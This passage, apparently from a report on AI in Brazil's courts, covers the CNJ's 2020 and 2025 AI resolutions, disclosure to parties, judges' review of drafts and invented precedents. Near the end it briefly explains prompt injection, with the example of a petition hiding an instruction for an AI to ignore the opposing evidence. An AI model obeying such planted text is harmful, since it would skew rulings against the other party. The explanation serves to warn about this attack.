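If most of the STF's work is repetitive, the court could try to reduce the repetition as well as process it faster. Binding precedents, which Congress introduced in 2004, were supposed to reduce it. They are short rules that lower courts and public authorities must follow. A team of mathematicians and lawyers examined five of these precedents in *Empirical analysis of binding precedent efficiency in Brazilian Supreme Court* (Tinarrage, Ennes and colleagues, 2025), using decisions up to 2018 that Supremo em Números had collected. The five concern handcuffs, access to evidence in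 criminal investigations, interest on late government payments, sentences for serious crimes and public employees' pay.

Cases that cite a precedent are easy to count, but to compare the periods before and after it, the researchers also had to find older cases on the same subject, which could not have cited it. They trained several classifiers on 29,743 decisions that cited a binding precedent, then ran them on 634,068 decisions in administrative and criminal law and plotted the matches by year. A method that used weighted word counts, much as VICTOR does, scored slightly better than the neural networks on the labelled decisions but missed some important legal events that they picked up. The larger collection had no labels to check against, so the researchers also read decisions themselves.

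They expected citations to rise after the STF published a precedent and then fall as the question became settled. For all five, citations kept rising. Tinarrage and colleagues suggest five reasons, in a different mixture for each precedent:

- A new precedent tells litigants that the STF considers the subject important and will hear cases about it.
- Different groups of litigants begin to use it for their own purposes.
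- Its wording creates new complications and ambiguities to argue about.
- It brings a new argument into the open and makes it respectable.
- Economic, political or social changes outside the court produce more disputes.

The researchers picked the five precedents partly because courts cited them so often, so the sample was likely to include failures and does not fairly represent all 58. The data also come only from the STF, so they would miss the thousands of disputes that a precedent may have prevented in lower courts. Still, the study shows that a clear rule from the top court can fail to stop repeat cases, and may sometimes encourage them.

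VICTOR addresses none of the five causes. It sorts appeals only after they reach the STF, often after years in other courts. Junquilho and Maia Filho found that the state was a party in most of the cases they studied, and that 12 of the 27 most common themes involved social security. If a public agency keeps contesting pension claims in cases it is likely to lose, faster sorting at the STF shortens the last stage of each dispute, but the agency can keep creating new disputes at the same rate.

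## Accountability: who answers when AI helps write a ruling

A draft ruling is harder to check than VICTOR's choice of theme, because most of it has no single right answer and a judge may sign it after changing very little. Brazil's rules clearly make the judge who signs responsible for the ruling, but they do much less to ensure that the judge could have noticed a mistake.

The CNJ published its rules as numbered articles in a resolution, the form Hartmann wanted the STF to use for its lottery. He is not known to have commented on these rules, on MARIA or on judges' use of chatbots. The Hartmann listed in the CNJ's programme for a 2020 debate on the rules is Fabiano Hartmann, a different person.

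### From the 2020 rules to the 2025 rules

The CNJ's *Resolução nº 332, de 21 de agosto de 2020* (2020) came out two years before ChatGPT. Under article 18, courts had to tell outside users, including parties and lawyers, when they used AI in the services they provided. For tools that helped prepare rulings, article 19 required courts to choose techniques mainly for their ability to explain the steps that led to a result, and the judge had to be able to supervise them. Article 26 provided for investigation of breaches and, where appropriate, punishment.

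Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, are hard to reconcile with article 19 because nobody can fully explain why one produced a particular sentence. In a case that began in 2023, the CNJ dismissed a challenge to judges' use of ChatGPT after an opinion from its technology committee, and noted that it had already set up a working group on the subject.

The outcome was the CNJ's *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025*, which repealed the 2020 rules. It took effect in July 2025, 120 days after publication (article 47), and gave courts a year from publication to adapt their existing systems. In February 2025, Itabira Online reported that Luiz Fernando Bandeira de Mello, the CNJ counsellor who supervised the drafting, had promised that "nobody will be judged by a robot".

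Resolution 615 classifies AI tools by risk. Article 10 bans some, including tools whose results a person cannot review and tools that predict crimes from someone's personality or behaviour as a basis for a ruling. An annex lists five high-risk uses and eight low-risk ones. The high-risk uses include weighing evidence (AR2), interpreting facts as crimes (AR3) and reaching conclusions about how a law or precedent applies to particular facts (AR4). Summarising documents (BR1), finding relevant precedents (BR2) and producing text to help a judge write a ruling (BR4) are low-risk, provided a person stays in charge.

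The court that builds or buys a tool decides its risk class under article 9, though a national AI committee can change it. High-risk tools need regular audits (article 11) and an impact assessment with public conclusions (article 14). The court only has to register low-risk tools and review them from time to time.

The difference between the low-risk category BR4 and the high-risk category AR4 can depend on what the judge types. A judge who tells a chatbot to write up a ruling for the tenant, for three stated reasons, is using it for a low-risk task. A judge who pastes in the file and asks who should win is using it for a high-risk one, though the two drafts may be identical. An auditor would need the instruction to tell the two uses apart, but it may not be available. Article 20 requires the generative AI that courts buy to protect privacy by design, including through an option not to store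 the history of instructions or to delete it.

BR5 leaves a wider gap because it classes a task as low-risk if the task only prepares for a high-risk one. A judge may not have a commercial chatbot weigh the testimony, but may apparently have it summarise the testimony first. If the summary leaves out a witness, the chatbot has already done some of the weighing. In *Quem decide o que o juiz vê?*, Barboza and Buss (2026) argue more broadly that the resolution regulates the risks of AI but leaves decisive stages of judging uncontrolled.

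### Private chatbots, and what happens to a judge who breaks the rules

Article 19 allows judges and their staff to use commercial chatbots, preferably through access that the court provides and monitors. If a court offers no AI tool made for judicial work, a judge may take out a private subscription. The judge must then complete the required training, keep sealed documents out of the chatbot unless they are anonymised or properly protected, avoid high-risk tasks and report the use to the court. The supplier may not train its models on the court's data without express authorisation. Article 20 extends the ban on high-risk tasks to private or external generative AI that the court buys.

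Whichever tool they use, judges remain "fully responsible" for their decisions and for the information in them (article 19, paragraph 3, and article 20).

The 2025 resolution is weaker on enforcement than the 2020 one. Article 40 has the national committee monitor breaches "without disciplinary character" and doesn't provide for punishment, though the committee can refer a problem to whichever body has the power to act. That body could be the CNJ itself, since article 103-B of the Constitution lets it oversee judges' duties and hear complaints against them, as *Resolução n. 615/2025 do Conselho Nacional de Justiça sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2026) sets out. A judge who misuses AI can therefore still be disciplined under the general rules for judges.

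The CNJ's *Resolução nº 674, de 25 de março de 2026* (2026) changed only article 15, on who sits on the national committee. The committee now has three CNJ counsellors instead of two, and one must be the counsellor in charge of the Council's handling of personal data. Members from the courts and the CNJ can vote, while representatives of the bar, prosecutors, public defenders and civil society can only speak at meetings.

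### An optional mention and a compulsory record

Under paragraph 6 of article 19, when generative AI helps to write a judicial act, the judge may mention this in the text but does not have to. The court's internal system must automatically record the AI use either way, for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. Article 33 repeats that the mention is up to whoever signs the ruling. It still requires courts to tell outside users about AI in their services, but they can do this with notices in their systems and explanatory guides. Under the 2020 resolution, a party could at least have argued that a ruling was one of the services covered by the duty to inform, but the 2025 text rules that argument out.

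The resolution gives different people access to different things:

| Who | What they can see | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| The court | The record itself | 19 and 21 |
| The national AI committee | What its audits and monitoring turn up, and the courts' summaries of private chatbot use | 19, 40 and 41 |
| The bar, prosecutors and public defenders | Audit and monitoring reports | 12 |
| The public | A list of the courts' AI tools with their risk levels, the conclusions of impact assessments and the committee's annual report | 14, 18 and 25 |
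| The parties to a case | What the public can see, plus whatever the judge chooses to mention | 19 and 33 |

No article gives the parties access to the record for their own case. A litigant who suspects that a chatbot misread the file could approach the bar association, which could ask the committee to consider an audit if there were signs of a violation of fundamental rights (article 5). That is a long process for getting a yes-or-no answer that the court already has in its system.

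The record may also be incomplete. A court can log what happens in its own software, but not what a judge does with a private AI subscription. It relies on the judge to report that use, and the resolution leaves the details of those reports to further regulation.

### How many judges tell the parties

Judges' use of AI has risen sharply, but only 5.5 percent systematically disclose when they use it, according to the CNJ survey reported on 2 December in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (Motta, 2026). CNJ rules do not require judges to disclose it.

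Among judges who use AI, the share who systematically disclose it is 5.5 percent if the reported percentage covers only users, or 11 percent if it covers all judges and half of them use AI. Other judges may mention it occasionally. Either way, a party cannot take a judge's silence to mean that no AI was involved.

Earlier figures are hard to compare with this one. In 2024 the CNJ also studied how judges and staff used generative AI, using ChatGPT to classify some of the text. But that year's finding that nearly half of the courts used generative AI counts institutions. *IA já está em 59% dos órgãos públicos* (Camargo, 2026) also seems to count institutions when it reports AI in 94 percent of the judiciary, 59 percent of federal and state public bodies, and 27 percent of city governments. A court with one classifier would count as much in the judiciary figure as a court where every judge drafts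 with a chatbot.

The compulsory records could give a much better picture if the CNJ used them to publish the number of AI-assisted rulings in each court every month and how often higher courts overturn them. Comparing them with other rulings would need care, since judges probably use AI more in routine cases, which higher courts may be less likely to overturn anyway.

### Signing a draft and checking it

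A judge who signs a ruling is formally responsible for it, and the CNJ can impose that responsibility with one sentence in a resolution. But the judge's review is effective only if the judge could have noticed an error in the time available. That depends on how many drafts arrive, what the judge has to open to check them, and the judge's habits.

Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho, a judge in São Paulo, seems to take checking seriously. In 2025 he moved from a domestic violence court to a civil court, and he told Galf (2026), in *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle*, that he took the post only because he was willing to explore AI. He described the work as absurd in volume and hugely repetitive. He discussed AI openly with his staff as they built it into their routine, and he says they do not delegate blindly and always check everything. But the volume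 of work that makes AI attractive also makes it hard to check everything.

Article 10 does not solve this problem. It bans tools that make the user entirely dependent on their results with no way to change them, but a judge can also stop checking a tool whose results can be freely changed. ASSIS, the Rio de Janeiro program that drafts in each judge's style, may make this more likely, since an odd phrase often prompts a reader to look again.

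MARIA's drafts also differ in how easy they are to check. A justice can probably spot a mistake quickly in a summary of their own vote. To see what is missing from a report of the facts in an appeal, someone has to open the file. To check a first analysis of a complaint that another court disobeyed an STF precedent, the reviewer needs to read the precedent and the other court's ruling and compare the facts. A clerk in the justice's office is presumably often the first to read these drafts, but the justice is equally responsible for all three kinds.

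The STF may have a rule on who must check a MARIA draft, and how, but none has been found. If the CNJ's resolution bound the STF, the analysis of complaints might count as high-risk under AR4, because whether a court disobeyed a precedent depends on how that precedent applies to particular facts.

### An invented precedent

If a judge signs a draft that cites a nonexistent precedent, the judge is formally responsible for the information in the ruling as well as the decision, and cannot blame the software. Effective review is also possible, because anyone can look up the case.

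EMERJ, Rio de Janeiro's school for judges, has a manual on using AI, written by Cláudio dell'Orto, the appeal judge who runs the school, and Walter Aranha Capanema, a professor. They warn judges about non-existent references and tell them to check every reference in the original source, including whether the precedent supports the argument, according to Queiroz (2026), in *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA*. The manual is not binding.

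This advice is sensible, but a busy judge will struggle to follow it. If a draft has twelve citations and each takes three minutes to check, the judge needs 36 minutes for one draft and twelve hours for twenty. If one of the twelve citations is invented, a judge who checks three at random has only a one in four chance of finding it.

Software can do part of this work in seconds by looking up every case number and flagging any that do not exist. But it would miss a real precedent that the draft misdescribes. Someone still has to read the precedent, or have a second AI system read it and then decide how far to trust that system's answer.

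The losing party's lawyer has a strong reason to look up a ruling's citations and can do so without knowing that AI helped write it, so invented precedents are one of the easier AI errors to catch after the judge has signed. Courts must also report adverse events involving AI to the national committee within 72 hours of identifying them (article 42). An invented precedent in a signed ruling arguably qualifies, because the article covers incidents that harm the service courts provide.

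### The Santa Catarina order

In September 2026, a court in the southern state of Santa Catarina issued an order that still contained instructions to an AI before the text of the decision (O Tempo's *Despacho em SC usa IA com comandos antes de decisão judicial* (2026)). As with the invented precedent, whoever signed the order is formally responsible for it.

The review clearly failed, at least at the last step, because anyone who read the final text from the top should have seen the stray instructions without looking anything up. This does not show that the order was wrong. The judge may have read an earlier version carefully before someone pasted the wrong text into the system. But a reviewer who misses stray instructions in a final check is unlikely to notice a missing fact.

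The slip also gave the parties more information than the CNJ's rules do. They learned that AI had helped and saw what someone had asked it to do. An auditor would need to see that request to tell whether the AI was asked to help with drafting or to decide the case. If the staff had deleted those lines, the parties would have had no right to know either fact.

### Should the parties know?

The main argument for leaving disclosure to the judge is that AI does not change who decides. Dell'Orto and Capanema write in their manual, "AI supports. The judge decides." Bandeira de Mello defended the resolution as a whole in much the same way. If they are right, the parties need the judge's reasons, which they can read and appeal against, but they no more need to know which software helped than which clerk did.

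Article 1 of the resolution calls for transparency about AI that does not harm the efficiency or credibility of judicial decisions, so the CNJ may also have feared that mentioning AI would give every losing party something to complain about. And if most judges use AI, a standard notice would soon become useless, because it would be little more informative than a statement that the judge used a computer.

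Queiroz, by contrast, points out that an internal record is no substitute for telling the parties. Like Belli and colleagues, he also worries about tools that select what a judge sees. Brochado and Soares (2026), in *A transparência no uso de IA generativa pelo Judiciário*, point to the limits of judicial self-regulation. Those limits are evident here, since the judiciary's own council left disclosure to judges, and outsiders have no vote on the committee that monitors them.

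The resolution is also hard to reconcile with its own principles. Article 3 requires AI tools to be contestable, which article 4 defines as the possibility of questioning and reviewing their results, but a party cannot question a summary without knowing that it exists.

The comparison with clerks also has a weakness, shown by the EMERJ manual's warning about prompt injection. Prompt injection means hiding instructions to an AI in a document so that the AI follows them when it reads the file. If a petition contained a line telling the reader to ignore the other side's evidence, a clerk would not obey it, but an AI might. The opposing lawyer would have good reason to search for such a line, but might not think to do so without knowing that the court uses AI to read the petition.

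The case for disclosure is stronger, provided the notice states what the tool did. A lawyer who reads "AI summarised the witness statements" knows what to check, and the parties often know the file better than anyone at the court. Since the court must keep a record anyway, it could add this information to the case file with little extra work. Some losing parties would appeal solely because AI was used, but higher courts could dismiss those appeals unless the parties identified an error in the ruling.
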